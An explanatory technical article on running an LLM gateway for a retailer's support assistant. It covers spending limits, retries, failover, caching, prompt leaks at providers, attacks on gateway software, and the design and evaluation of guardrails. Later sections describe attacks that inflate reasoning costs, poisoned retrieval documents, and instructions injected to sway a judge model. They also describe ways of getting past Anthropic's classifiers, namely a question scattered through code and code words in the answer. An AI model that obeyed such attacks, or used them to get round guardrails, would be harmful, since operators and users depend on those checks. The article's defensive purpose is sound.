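1. It reads the virtual key that came with the request. A virtual key is a password that the gateway issues to one application or team and that works only at that gateway. It tells the gateway which models the application may use and how much it may spend.
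2. It counts the input tokens, works out the highest possible cost and refuses the request if that would break a limit.
3. It runs any guardrails that the retailer has placed on inputs.
4. It looks for a stored answer to the same question.
5. If it finds none, it chooses a provider and model, converts the request to that provider's format and attaches the provider's real key.
6. It forwards the request, and retries or switches providers if the call fails.
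7. It passes the answer back, piece by piece if the application streams.
8. It reads the token counts that the provider reports at the end, charges them to the application's budget and writes a log entry.

Ordinary web proxies do most of these jobs too, but their usual methods assume that requests are small, similar and cheap to repeat.

| Function | Ordinary web proxy | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Counts requests | Counts tokens or money |
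| Load balancing | Assumes that every server gives the same reply | Has to allow for differences in quality, price and context length |
| Timeout | Limits the total time | Limits the wait for the first token and the gaps between tokens |
| Retry | Costs almost nothing | May cost as much as the first attempt and produce a different answer |
| Cache | Matches the exact address | May also match questions with different wording |

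### Why a request limit doesn't limit the bill

Suppose the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A request with 1,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs $0.0075. One with 200,000 input tokens and 30,000 output tokens costs $1.05, or 140 times as much. A customer limited to 60 requests an hour could therefore cost the retailer from $0.45 to $63 an hour.

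If all the retailer's million daily requests were small, they would cost $7,500 a day. If 1% became large, that 1% would cost $10,500 a day, more than the other 99% combined, but a graph of requests per second would not show the change. OWASP calls this risk unbounded consumption. It can arise without an attacker, for example if a customer pastes in a whole product manual or a faulty search step returns 200 passages instead of two.

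Token limits help the retailer stay within the provider's rate limits, but dollar limits protect a budget better because an output token costs five times as much as an input token at these prices.

### Reserving the maximum cost

The exact cost of a request isn't available until the answer is complete. If a gateway checks only past spending, it can admit many simultaneous requests that together exceed the limit. Suppose an application has a $10 limit and has spent $9.50 when 100 requests arrive at once, each of which will cost $1.05. The gateway admits all 100 because recorded spending is still below $10, and total spending reaches $114.50.

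To prevent this, the gateway can set aside the highest possible cost of each request before the request runs:

1. It counts the input tokens, $n$, and reads the request's output limit, $m$.
2. It calculates the reservation $R = p_{\text{in}}\,n + p_{\text{out}}\,m$, where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.
3. It admits the request only if

$$S + \sum_j R_j + R \leq L$$

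where $S$ is the money already spent, $R_j$ is the reservation for each request still running and $L$ is the limit. The gateway has to check the limit and record the reservation in a single operation, or two requests could claim the same money.

4. When the request finishes, the gateway deletes the reservation and adds the actual cost to $S$.

Suppose a customer has a daily limit of $1 and has used $0.90. The gateway reserves $0.033 for a request with 1,000 input tokens and an output limit of 2,000 tokens. The answer takes only 300 tokens, so the gateway charges $0.0075 and releases the remaining $0.0255. If the customer had instead already used $0.98, the gateway could refuse the request or lower its output limit to about 1,100 tokens.

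However, reservations tie up money. In this example the reservation is more than four times the actual cost, so a busy application will sometimes turn away requests it could have afforded. A lower output limit ties up less money but cuts off more answers, especially with models whose thinking tokens count toward the limit. Even if only one answer in a thousand exceeded the limit, the retailer would have a thousand answers cut off each day.

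The gateway also has to release every reservation, including those for requests that fail. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in the LiteLLM gateway's count of running requests. The gateway added one when a request started but did not subtract it if the provider timed out or returned an error. The count eventually reached its maximum, and from then on the gateway rejected every request with a 429, although none were running. If the retailer allowed 100 requests at a time and 1% of its calls failed, the same bug would lock it out in about 14 minutes. The fix is to subtract one however the request ends, or to let each entry expire after a few minutes.

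A dropped connection raises a similar problem, because the gateway never receives the final token counts. It can count the text it has relayed, but that count leaves out hidden thinking tokens. The safer choice is to treat the whole reservation as spent until the provider's usage report shows the true figure.

### Loops, caps and cut-offs

A limit on each request doesn't control an agent that keeps making requests. Each pass through the tool loop resends the whole context, including the results of earlier calls. If the first pass has $c$ input tokens and each later pass adds $d$, then $N$ passes use

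$$Nc + \frac{d\,N(N-1)}{2}$$

input tokens in total. Suppose $c$ is 2,000, $d$ is 1,000 and each pass writes 300 tokens. Three passes cost about $0.04, ten cost $0.24 and 100 cost $15.90. An agent that makes 33 times as many passes therefore costs almost 400 times as much. Providers often charge less for context they have recently processed, which lowers these figures, but the cost still grows much faster than the number of passes.

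The retailer can stop a loop after ten passes, or sooner if the model makes the same tool call with the same arguments three times. These rules fit best in the application because it runs the loop. A gateway handles each request separately, so it can limit a whole task only if the application labels each request with a task number.

Larger caps then cover each customer, each virtual key and the whole application. An attacker can use the cap on the whole application to shut the service down. If the retailer normally spends $7,500 a day and caps spending at $10,000, about 2,400 of the large requests would use up the difference and leave every other customer without an assistant. Tight limits on each customer make this harder, though an attacker with many accounts could still do it. When spending nears the overall cap, the retailer could send an alert, switch to a cheaper model and fall back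 to prepared answers before it refuses requests.

Money is wasted when, for example, a model keeps generating a long answer after the customer has closed the page. The application should notify the gateway when this happens, and the gateway should cancel the call to the provider. Otherwise the model may continue until it finishes or reaches its output limit.

### Text that makes a model think for longer

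Attackers can also raise costs by exploiting models that reason before answering. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that such models can produce long, repetitive reasoning even for a sum like 2 + 3. Several kinds of attack make this worse.

*OverThink* (2025) describes an attack that places decoy problems in public content the model will read, in order to increase the number of reasoning tokens and therefore the bill. The answer can remain correct and harmless, in which case checking the output won't reveal the attack. The paper also cites an earlier attack that produced up to nine times as many reasoning steps by adding an optimized string to the prompt. Finding that string required access to the model's internal calculations, so the method is hard to use against a closed model.

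*CODE* (2026) describes an attack that plants documents in the collection an application searches, using contradictions to make the model reason for longer. The attacker doesn't need access to the model. The retailer's assistant would be exposed to this attack if it searched old support tickets, since customers write them. An old return policy left in the index beside the new one might have a similar effect by accident.

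The attack in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) makes the model write words such as "Wait" and "But" whenever it seems about to finish a thought. It relies on an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. Customers who can only type text cannot supply one directly, so the attack matters mainly to operators who run models themselves and load files from strangers.

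The output limit keeps all of these attacks from running up an unlimited bill. If ordinary reasoning takes 1,000 tokens and an attack multiplies that by nine, the reasoning costs $0.135 instead of $0.015. A limit of 2,000 output tokens caps that cost at $0.03, but the model may run out of tokens before it writes any answer. The retailer also still has to find the text responsible. It could compare the average number of thinking tokens used when each document is retrieved, since a planted document should have an unusually high average.

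### Retries that make an outage worse

Many of the visible failures on Microsoft's model-serving platform were timeouts or exhausted resources, which a retry can often resolve. A gateway should retry errors such as 500, 504 and 529, but should retry a 429 only after the wait the provider specifies. It should not retry a request that the provider rejected as malformed, because the same request will fail again.

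Retries can do harm when many clients make them at the same time. Pandey and Singh ran 100 agents at once against a mock provider that returned an error. All 100 waited the same fixed time and retried together, which exceeded the provider's rate limit. They then waited and retried together again. Although the original error was brief, a quarter of the requests failed permanently.

Suppose a provider accepts 20 requests a second and each client gives up after three retries. If 100 clients all retry at the same moment, once a second, 20 get through each time and 40 are still rejected after the third retry. If they spread their retries evenly over five seconds, all 100 get through.

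Clients can spread themselves out without communicating by adding a random delay, known as jitter. The usual method also lengthens the delay after each failure. Before retry number $k$, the client waits

$$w_k = u \times \min(w_{\max},\, b \cdot 2^k)$$

where $u$ is a new random number between 0 and 1, $b$ is a base time and $w_{\max}$ is the longest permitted wait. With a base of one second, the first retry comes within two seconds, the second within four and the third within eight.

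A gateway can also use a circuit breaker, a rule that stops calls to a failing provider. For example, if half the calls in 30 seconds fail, the gateway might send nothing for a minute and then let a few test requests through. This gives the provider time to recover, and customers see an error message immediately instead of waiting while several retries fail.

Retries also cost money. Pandey and Singh point out that providers bill for tokens generated before a stream breaks, so each wave of retries can add to the bill without completing any task. The number of attempts multiplies if several layers of software retry independently. If the provider's client library, the application and the gateway each make up to three attempts, one request can become 27. The simplest solution is to let only one layer retry.

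Unlike a repeated model call, a repeated tool call might move money. Suppose the payment system issues the $40 refund but the confirmation gets lost. If the application tries again, the customer could receive $80. The application should give each refund a unique number and send the same number with every retry, so the payment code can detect and ignore repeats.

### Switching to another model

If retries fail, the gateway can send the request to a second provider (failover). Suppose each provider is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 3.6 hours a month. If their outages are independent, both are down only 0.0025% of the time, or about one minute a month. A gateway that is itself down 0.1% of the time adds about 43 minutes a month, which is most of the remaining downtime. An outage at a shared cloud platform or a common software bug could also make both providers unavailable at once.

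Failover gives the customer an answer from a different model. The second model may interpret the system prompt differently, refuse different requests, call tools differently or have a shorter maximum context. Suppose the usual model answers 95% of questions correctly and the substitute 90%. The assistant would handle about 83,000 requests during a two-hour outage. With failover, about 75,000 of them would get a correct answer instead of an apology. About 8,000 would get a wrong answer, 4,000 more than usual. The outage would also disappear from the error graph, so the extra wrong answers could go unnoticed.

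This trade-off is good for delivery questions but worse for refunds. The retailer could let the substitute answer questions but hold refund requests until the usual model is available again. It should run its evaluation set on the substitute before relying on it, and again whenever the prompt changes. It should confirm that the second provider will accept 12 requests a second at short notice, because a rate limit high enough for occasional tests would be too low when traffic switches over.

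The lost conversation turns that Pandey and Singh found also involved failover. Their test software kept all conversation histories in one shared store and sent the relevant history to the substitute when the first provider failed. This worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100, their score for how well context survived the switch fell to about 28%. The substitute was missing turns and also received fragments of other people's conversations. In a shop's customer service chat, this could reveal one customer's address to another. They fixed the fault by giving each conversation its own copy of the history before any step that waits on the network.

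These findings show how such faults arise, but not how common they are. Two of the five failures in the catalogue come from the researchers' own tests, and the other three come from LiteLLM's public bug reports. The shared store was part of their test setup, not a gateway in commercial use. Both researchers work for a vendor, Metriqual, and may have a commercial interest in showing that ordinary monitoring is inadequate.

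### Caches that match by meaning

A cache saves money by returning a stored answer instead of calling the model. An exact cache returns one only if the new request is identical to an old one, which is rare when customers use their own words. A semantic cache also accepts questions that seem to mean the same thing. It converts each question into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a whole sentence, and compares the new list $a$ with each stored list $b$:

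$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The result is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction. If the result is above a threshold, such as 0.95, the cache returns the stored answer.

Similar questions can have opposite answers. "Can I return a kettle that arrived six weeks ago?" and "Can I return a kettle that arrived cracked six weeks ago?" differ by one word, but the first falls under the 30-day rule and the second under the 90-day rule. If the cache treats them as the same, it sends the customer with the cracked kettle a fluent but incorrect refusal without passing the question to the model.

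Each cached answer saves little compared with the cost of a mistake. If the cache answered 30% of the retailer's requests, it would save 300,000 calls at $0.0075 each, or $2,250 a day. At $40 each, 57 false promises a day, or about one in every 5,300 cached answers, would cancel that saving. Raising the threshold reduces mistakes but also reduces the number of matches.

The retailer could still use a semantic cache for a reviewed list of general questions, such as whether it ships to Ireland. The retailer should keep separate entries for each language and clear them when a policy changes. The cache should never share an answer that depends on an order or on earlier messages. It also shouldn't store answers automatically, because if a customer tricks the assistant into a false statement, the cache could serve that statement to other customers.

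Providers' caching of recently processed context doesn't carry this risk, because it reuses part of the calculation for an identical opening stretch of the prompt and the model still writes a new answer.

### Streams that break or arrive scrambled

A gateway can retry a failed request unnoticed only if the customer hasn't seen any of the answer. If a stream fails after showing "You have 90 days to", a second attempt may begin differently or state another number. If the gateway appends the new text, the customer sees a jumbled reply. The application can instead replace the partial answer with the new one, or keep the partial answer and display an error. Holding back the answer until it is complete avoids the problem but gives up streaming.

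The 200 status arrives before the text, so to detect a broken stream, the gateway should treat a stream as complete only when it receives the final message with the stop reason. A long silence is harder to interpret, because a model may send no text for a minute while it reasons. Proxies that close idle connections after 30 seconds will cut off such requests while the model is still working.

The application should never act on an incomplete tool call. Some software tries to repair incomplete data by adding the missing brackets. If a call to refund $40 is cut off after the "4", the repaired call is for $4, a valid amount that passes any check on the maximum refund.

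Pandey and Singh also describe a bug that merged separate tool calls. A model can request several calls at once, and each arriving piece carries a number that shows which call it belongs to. LiteLLM reset its counter for every piece from one source, Ollama, a program for running models. Every call therefore had the number 0, and the application joined their arguments into one string. If the retailer's assistant looked up two orders at once, it might receive

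`{"order": 1041}{"order": 1042}`

which is not valid data. The application saved the string in the conversation history, and the error appeared only on the next turn, when it looked like a network problem. LiteLLM's developers fixed the bug by keeping one counter for the whole stream. An operator can guard against similar faults by checking that each call's arguments are valid before it stores or runs them.

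### Two million prompts with fake secrets

A gateway has to read each prompt to count its tokens and convert its format. The provider and any company in between also read it. Operators often rely on a zero data retention setting, under which the provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers. In November 2026, the security company Dragos published a test of whether providers keep such promises.

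Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports that Dragos sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens, fake secrets that reveal when someone uses them. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, each prompt carried unique web links and credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. Any attempt to use one therefore identified the prompt, model, router and privacy setting involved.

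The test ran from July to November and found evidence of theft at three hosting providers. None of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained about 200 AWS keys, and the attackers tried some of them within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. If so, a retention setting would have made no difference, because the theft happened before the provider had anything to delete. In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests carried the zero retention setting.

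According to Dragos, the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers handled those requests alongside the test prompts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

Other leaks happened without a break-in. Sellers in an open marketplace offered models at the lowest price, recorded the prompts they received and tried the passwords in them. Dragos also found a router that forwarded some requests to this marketplace without customers' knowledge. The researchers traced these hidden steps by sending links and deliberately faulty requests that exposed each system along the way. They mapped about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system they couldn't identify.

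Someone who tries to log in with a secret key from a prompt has almost certainly read the prompt, but a visit to a link is weaker evidence because it could come from an automatic security scan. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the Chinese company MiniMax gave this explanation after its systems opened links from some requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax said it had stored only web and network addresses and had since turned the scan off on the routes it had confirmed. Dragos describes a case at an unnamed Chinese lab that is harder to explain. Someone posted a secret link in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

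Three is probably an undercount, because the method can't detect a thief who copies prompts but never uses the secrets. The retailer also can't use the result to estimate the odds that its own provider is leaking, because Dragos tested only a selection of services and didn't name the three. Dragos's report led OpenRouter to drop three providers, remove zero retention status from 125 endpoints and notify customers who might be affected, according to the company's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter said the test had found no breach of its own systems. It also listed notices from providers, including one from Together AI about leaked prompts from June and July.

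The retailer can reduce its exposure by choosing its providers by name instead of accepting the cheapest available. On OpenRouter, it can restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints. Opting out of training isn't enough, because a provider can keep data without training on it. The application can also replace names and addresses with labels such as "CUSTOMER_1" and put the real values back in the finished reply. This fails when the model needs the real value, for instance to spot a misspelled street name.

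The retailer could also run a small version of Dragos's test. Sending 1,000 prompts with fake keys each day would cost $7.50, at $0.0075 per prompt. If they were spread evenly, one would go out every 86 seconds, so a thief who copied everything for ten minutes would pick up about seven.

### Attacks on gateway software

An operator that runs its own gateway sends requests through one fewer outside company, but it must secure the gateway software. Microsoft (2026) investigated a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. The attackers probably combined two flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to tools, and the other could let an attacker bypass the login.

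Once inside, the attackers read the gateway's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts. These included the providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the password to its database. The attackers used the password to copy the tables of models and virtual keys. They also installed software to mine cryptocurrency and left themselves a way back in. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* adds that outside researchers have linked the Qilin ransomware group to attacks using the same two flaws.

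Another attack abuses the gateway's ability to send requests to any address. In LiteLLM, an administrator can change the address for a model and press a button to test the new setting. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports attempts to point this test at an outside server so that the gateway would send its provider key there. The retailer can block this by letting the gateway connect only to its chosen providers' addresses.

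Attackers also search widely for exposed gateways. The security company GreyNoise set up a decoy AI system and recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies*. One aim was to find badly configured proxies that would give free access to paid models. Because the system was a decoy, the count doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed.

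The installation files can also be compromised. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data*, from August 2026, describes a leak of organizations' data after an attack on the LiteLLM package, and traces the attack to a poisoned security scanner. Installing the package was enough to expose an organization, even if its own systems had no flaw. Heaton's *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (2026) lists LiteLLM among six suppliers that disclosed leaked secrets within about a week in October. The retailer should install a specific, reviewed version of its gateway instead of automatically taking the newest one, but it also has to apply security fixes quickly. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine updates briefly and make an exception for urgent fixes.

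A malicious gateway can change answers as well as read them. ThreatCluster's *Malicious LLM Proxy Routers Compromise AI Security* summarizes a test of 28 paid and 400 free routers, of which nine inserted harmful commands and 17 accessed planted AWS credentials. Because most of the routers were free, the results may not apply to established paid ones. For the retailer, an altered tool call is as dangerous as one caused by prompt injection. The payment code's checks on the order, amount and card guard against both, because they don't depend on where the call came from.

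Microsoft recommends that operators protect a gateway as strictly as their most sensitive store of passwords. They should require a login for every function and keep the management pages off the internet. Provider keys belong in a dedicated secret store instead of environment variables. Each team should have its own virtual key with a spending limit, which caps what a thief can spend with a stolen key. Attackers who steal the provider's key, as they did from the LiteLLM gateway, can bypass that limit by calling the provider directly, so the retailer also needs a spending limit on its account with the provider.

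## Guardrails: checking inputs and outputs

Guardrails check what a text says, unlike spending limits, which apply whatever the prompt contains. Recitation filters and grounding checks compare an answer with a known document. Most guardrails have no such document, so they estimate whether a message is an attack or an answer is harmful.

### Why matching words isn't enough

The retailer's checkout page probably sits behind a web application firewall, a program that blocks requests containing known attack patterns, such as SQL injection. This works fairly well because an attack on a database has to follow the database's grammar. Attacks on a language model are harder to match with patterns because they can use any wording in any language.

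Suppose the retailer blocks every message that contains both "ignore" and "previous". The rule stops a customer who writes, "Please ignore my previous message, I found the receipt." But it lets through "The returns desk has already approved $180 for this order", which contains no suspicious words and is an attack only if the claim is false.

Trained classifiers can make similar mistakes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes false alarms on "coke" meaning the drink, "shoot" meaning photography and "kill the lights". Harmful and harmless answers on a subject often use mostly the same words, but differ in how much practical detail they give and what that detail is for.

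### Four kinds of check

| Check | What it reads | What it returns | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rule | Text | Match or no match | Usually under a millisecond | Almost nothing |
| Small classifier | The request, the answer or both | A score, often with a category | Tens of milliseconds | A small model running beside the main one |
| Judge model | The text and a written policy | A verdict, often with reasons | About a second, or several if it reasons first | Can exceed the cost of the answer |
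| Probe | The main model's internal activations | A score at each token | Almost none | Almost nothing for whoever runs the model |

Pattern rules suit text with a fixed form, such as card numbers and provider keys. A small classifier is a model trained on labeled examples of good and bad text. It handles new wording better than a rule does, but may miss kinds of harm that its examples didn't cover.

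A judge model is a general language model that compares the text with a written policy. The retailer can change the policy by editing a sentence, without retraining the model. At the token prices in the gateway example, a judge that reads 1,300 tokens and writes a 50-token verdict costs about half a cent, compared with three-quarters of a cent for the answer itself. If the judge first writes 500 tokens of reasoning, the check costs 1.2 cents and takes almost seven seconds at 80 tokens a second. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can inject instructions meant to change its verdict.

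A probe uses activations, the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. The simplest kind is

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are weights learned from labeled examples, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many.

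The retailer can't build a probe for a model it reaches through a provider's API, because the provider doesn't expose the activations. Operators that run their own models can, but they need to retest the probe whenever they update the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles or halves its false alarms at the same threshold. Fewer false alarms can be a bad sign, because the probe may also be catching fewer attacks.

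### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 0.1% of the retailer's million daily requests are attempts to trick the assistant into an undeserved refund. A classifier with 95% sensitivity flags 950 of these 1,000 bad requests. If its specificity is 99%, it also flags 1% of the 999,000 good ones, or 9,990. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are correct.

In general, the share of flags that are right is

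$$\frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

where $s$ is the sensitivity, $c$ is the specificity and $b$ is the base rate, the share of all requests that are bad. When bad requests are rare, specificity matters most. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would improve the share only to 9.1%, while raising the specificity to 99.9% would improve it to 49%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a defense that stops 90% of attacks and passes 99.9% of harmless interactions is right in 47.4% of its interventions.

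Many published tests hide this problem because they contain a much higher share of bad items than real traffic does. If half of the requests were bad, 99% of the same classifier's flags would be right.

### Setting the threshold

A classifier returns a score, and the operator chooses how high it must be before the system acts. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more bad requests. Suppose each missed bad request costs the retailer $40, and each flagged request costs $5 for staff to handle. The sensitivities and specificities below are illustrative.

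| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags a day | Flags that are right | Bad requests missed | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | None | None | 0 | None | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| Low | 95% | 99% | 10,940 | 8.7% | 50 | $56,700 |
| Medium | 80% | 99.9% | 1,799 | 44% | 200 | $16,995 |
| High | 60% | 99.99% | 700 | 86% | 400 | $19,500 |

With the low threshold, the retailer loses more money than it would with no check. The check breaks even when 12.5% of the requests it flags are bad, the same figure as for passing refund questions to staff. If a missed bad request could cost $10,000, the break-even figure would fall to 0.05%, and thousands of false alarms would be worth accepting.

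Operators have little choice of threshold for some checks. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of one reasoning guard's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1. With false alarms limited to 1%, the guard kept about a tenth of its sensitivity. A classifier that gave a label without reasoning produced scores that matched its accuracy much better.

The retailer can set a threshold from its own traffic. It could collect 9,999 requests that staff have confirmed are harmless, score them, and flag a new request only if it scores above the tenth-highest. If new harmless requests resemble the sample, each has at most a 0.1% chance (10 in 10,000) of being flagged. *ConformalGuard* (2026) applies this method to phishing emails, with a separate limit for each level of response. The method controls how many legitimate emails the system acts on, but doesn't guarantee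 how many phishing emails it catches.

The sample used to set a detector's threshold has to come from real customers, because neatly written test questions lack the typing errors, anger and pasted emails that might cause false alarms. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) therefore tests detectors with thresholds set on real users' prompts as well as on a curated collection.

### Second checks and milder responses

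A second check can remove most of the false alarms before they reach staff. Suppose a judge model reviews the 10,940 requests flagged at the low threshold, confirms 95% of the bad ones and clears 95% of the good ones. About 1,400 flags remain, and 64% of them are correct. The daily cost falls to about $11,000, including $130 for the judge. Running the same judge on every request would cost over $12,000 a day for the judge alone.

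The judge's 95% figures must come from tests on flagged requests, which are harder to classify than average. If the judge and the classifier both mistake angry customers for attackers, the judge will clear few of those false alarms.

The retailer could instead check only the requests where an attack could succeed. If 900 of the 1,000 bad requests are among its 20,000 daily refund questions, the original classifier would flag 1,046 of those questions, and 82% of the flags would be correct. In total, 145 bad requests would get through, including the 100 that were never checked, and the daily cost would again be about $11,000.

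The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the application does next:

- **Log** the request and answer it normally. A good customer notices nothing, but the log only helps staff investigate an attack afterwards.
- **Reroute** the request to a person or to a model with fewer abilities. A good customer may get a slower or poorer answer.
- **Rewrite** the answer, for example by removing an unsupported promise. This can also remove a correct statement or introduce a new error.
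- **Block** the request. A good customer gets no help.

If the retailer sends flagged requests to a model that can answer questions but can't issue refunds, a false alarm might cost 50 cents instead of $5. The low threshold would then cost $7,470 a day, the cheapest option so far. An operator can also combine responses, for instance by logging requests that score above one threshold and blocking those that score above a higher one.

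### Checking an answer while it streams

When an application streams an answer, it can delete bad text from the customer's screen, but the customer may already have read or copied it. Developers therefore have to hold some text back, score the answer while it is incomplete, or accept that customers will see some bad text.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compared the delays in a simulation. Their average answer had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. For a model that writes 80 tokens a second, the figures are:

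| Method | Delay | What the customer can see before a check |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer and check it once | No text for about two seconds | Nothing |
| Pause the model after each chunk | 576 milliseconds in total | Nothing |
| Check each chunk while the model writes the next | 36 milliseconds in total | Nothing |
| Show text at once and check at the end | None while reading | The whole answer |

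The third method works because the model takes 125 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so the check on one chunk finishes before the next is ready. At 320 tokens a second, the check is slower than the writing, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the guard's time per token by the model's. If this ratio is below 1, the verdict arrives before the next token would reach the user. The guard by Lenin and colleagues takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 answers at once, which gives a ratio of about 0.03 for a model that takes 12.5 milliseconds per token.

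A chunk that passes the check can still turn out to be part of a harmful statement. Lenin and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which could lead to a textbook overview or a dangerous procedure. A guard that stops the answer there may block a legitimate lesson, but waiting for more evidence may let the dangerous part reach the user.

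Their guard stops an answer if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two in a row score at least 0.70. The first rule can catch a very short harmful answer. The second catches a gradual change without reacting to a single moderate score. Pattern rules have a similar timing problem. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) examines rules that require two conditions, using a method that withholds the chunk that satisfies the second. If the retailer's rule looks for "free" and "courier", the customer may still see whichever word comes first.

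Repeated checks increase the number of false alarms. If each of 16 checks had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly stopping a good answer, 1.6% of good answers would be cut short. SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, but also flagged 7.41% of safe ones at some point.

A guard can also appear to catch harm early because it is reacting to the question. In Lenin and colleagues' first training set, 98% of the harmful answers were harmful from the first token, so the guard could score well from that token alone. They tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, and it classified both correctly in only 13.9% of pairs. Further training on such pairs helped reduce false positives by 38%. *NExT-Guard* (2026) found a related fault in two other streaming guards, which often stopped answers before the first word that human reviewers had marked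 as unsafe.

Tool calls don't need to stream, so the retailer can finish every check before it issues a refund, even if it shows the accompanying reply immediately.

### How open guardrail models compare

Several developers publish guardrail models that operators can download, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models, along with OpenAI's commercial moderation tool and their own BabelGuard, in 13 language settings. They took rules from AI laws and official guidance in each region and wrote test items directly in the local language. The items included requests that openly broke a rule, requests disguised as professional inquiries, and answers close to the line between allowed and forbidden.

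The last column below gives average F1 on six older multilingual benchmarks. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| Guard | Plain requests caught | Disguised requests caught | Bad answers caught | Harmless plain requests flagged | F1 on older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 97% | 49% | 6% | 0.82 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 72% | 44% | 27% | 0.71 |
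| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 21% | 24% | 22% | 0.77 |
| Nemotron-8B | 59% | 14% | 9% | 16% | 0.76 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 44% | 4% | 3% | 6% | 0.69 |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 30% | 16% | 3% | 4% | 0.55 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.57 |

The first two guards had an advantage because only they received the relevant rule with each item. BabelGuard had also trained on other BabelSafe examples. The other guards' low scores therefore show that a general guard often fails to enforce a rule it wasn't given, not that these guards miss 96% or more of all harmful text. The retailer would have the same problem if it expected a general guard to stop false promises about refunds.

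Wrongful blocking varies just as much. *Exstill* (2026) tested guards on 72,229 items in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, German and Chinese. The paper's own larger guard flagged 9.8% of harmless content, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Qwen3Guard flagged 17.8% to 29.2%. In the SentGuard tests, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 9.9% to 59.4% of safe answers, depending on the benchmark.

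A 9.8% rate would mean about 98,000 wrongly flagged requests a day for the retailer. Its actual rate would probably be lower, because benchmarks often deliberately include harmless text that sounds dangerous, while most of the retailer's customers ask about deliveries.

All these comparisons come from developers of competing guards, and scores for the same guard can differ between reports. On answers from the multilingual benchmark PolyGuardPrompts, Lenin and colleagues give Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B an F1 of 0.781, while Zhao and colleagues give it 0.71. One possible reason is that Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", which testers can count as safe or unsafe. Labels are also uncertain, as human reviewers agreed with BabelSafe's labels 81.6% of the time on average.

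The retailer should test a few guards on its own messages, separately in each language. If a guard flags none of 3,000 harmless Spanish messages, its actual false alarm rate for similar messages could still be as high as 0.1%.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Model providers also put guardrails around their own models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025) described a system that Anthropic trained on artificial examples. A "constitution" of rules in ordinary language specified what was allowed. For example, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making banned chemical weapons.

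The first system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It used 23.7% more compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. In the best-known red-team test, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype of this system withstood thousands of hours of human attacks but refused too many harmless requests. The first system, which needs less compute, matched the prototype's robustness only on artificial tests. In a later public challenge, participants found one universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on most forbidden questions.

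Further tests found two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through harmless-looking text, such as computer code, and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also tell the model to use code words in its answer, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals. The system checked inputs and outputs separately, so neither check had enough information to detect these attacks.

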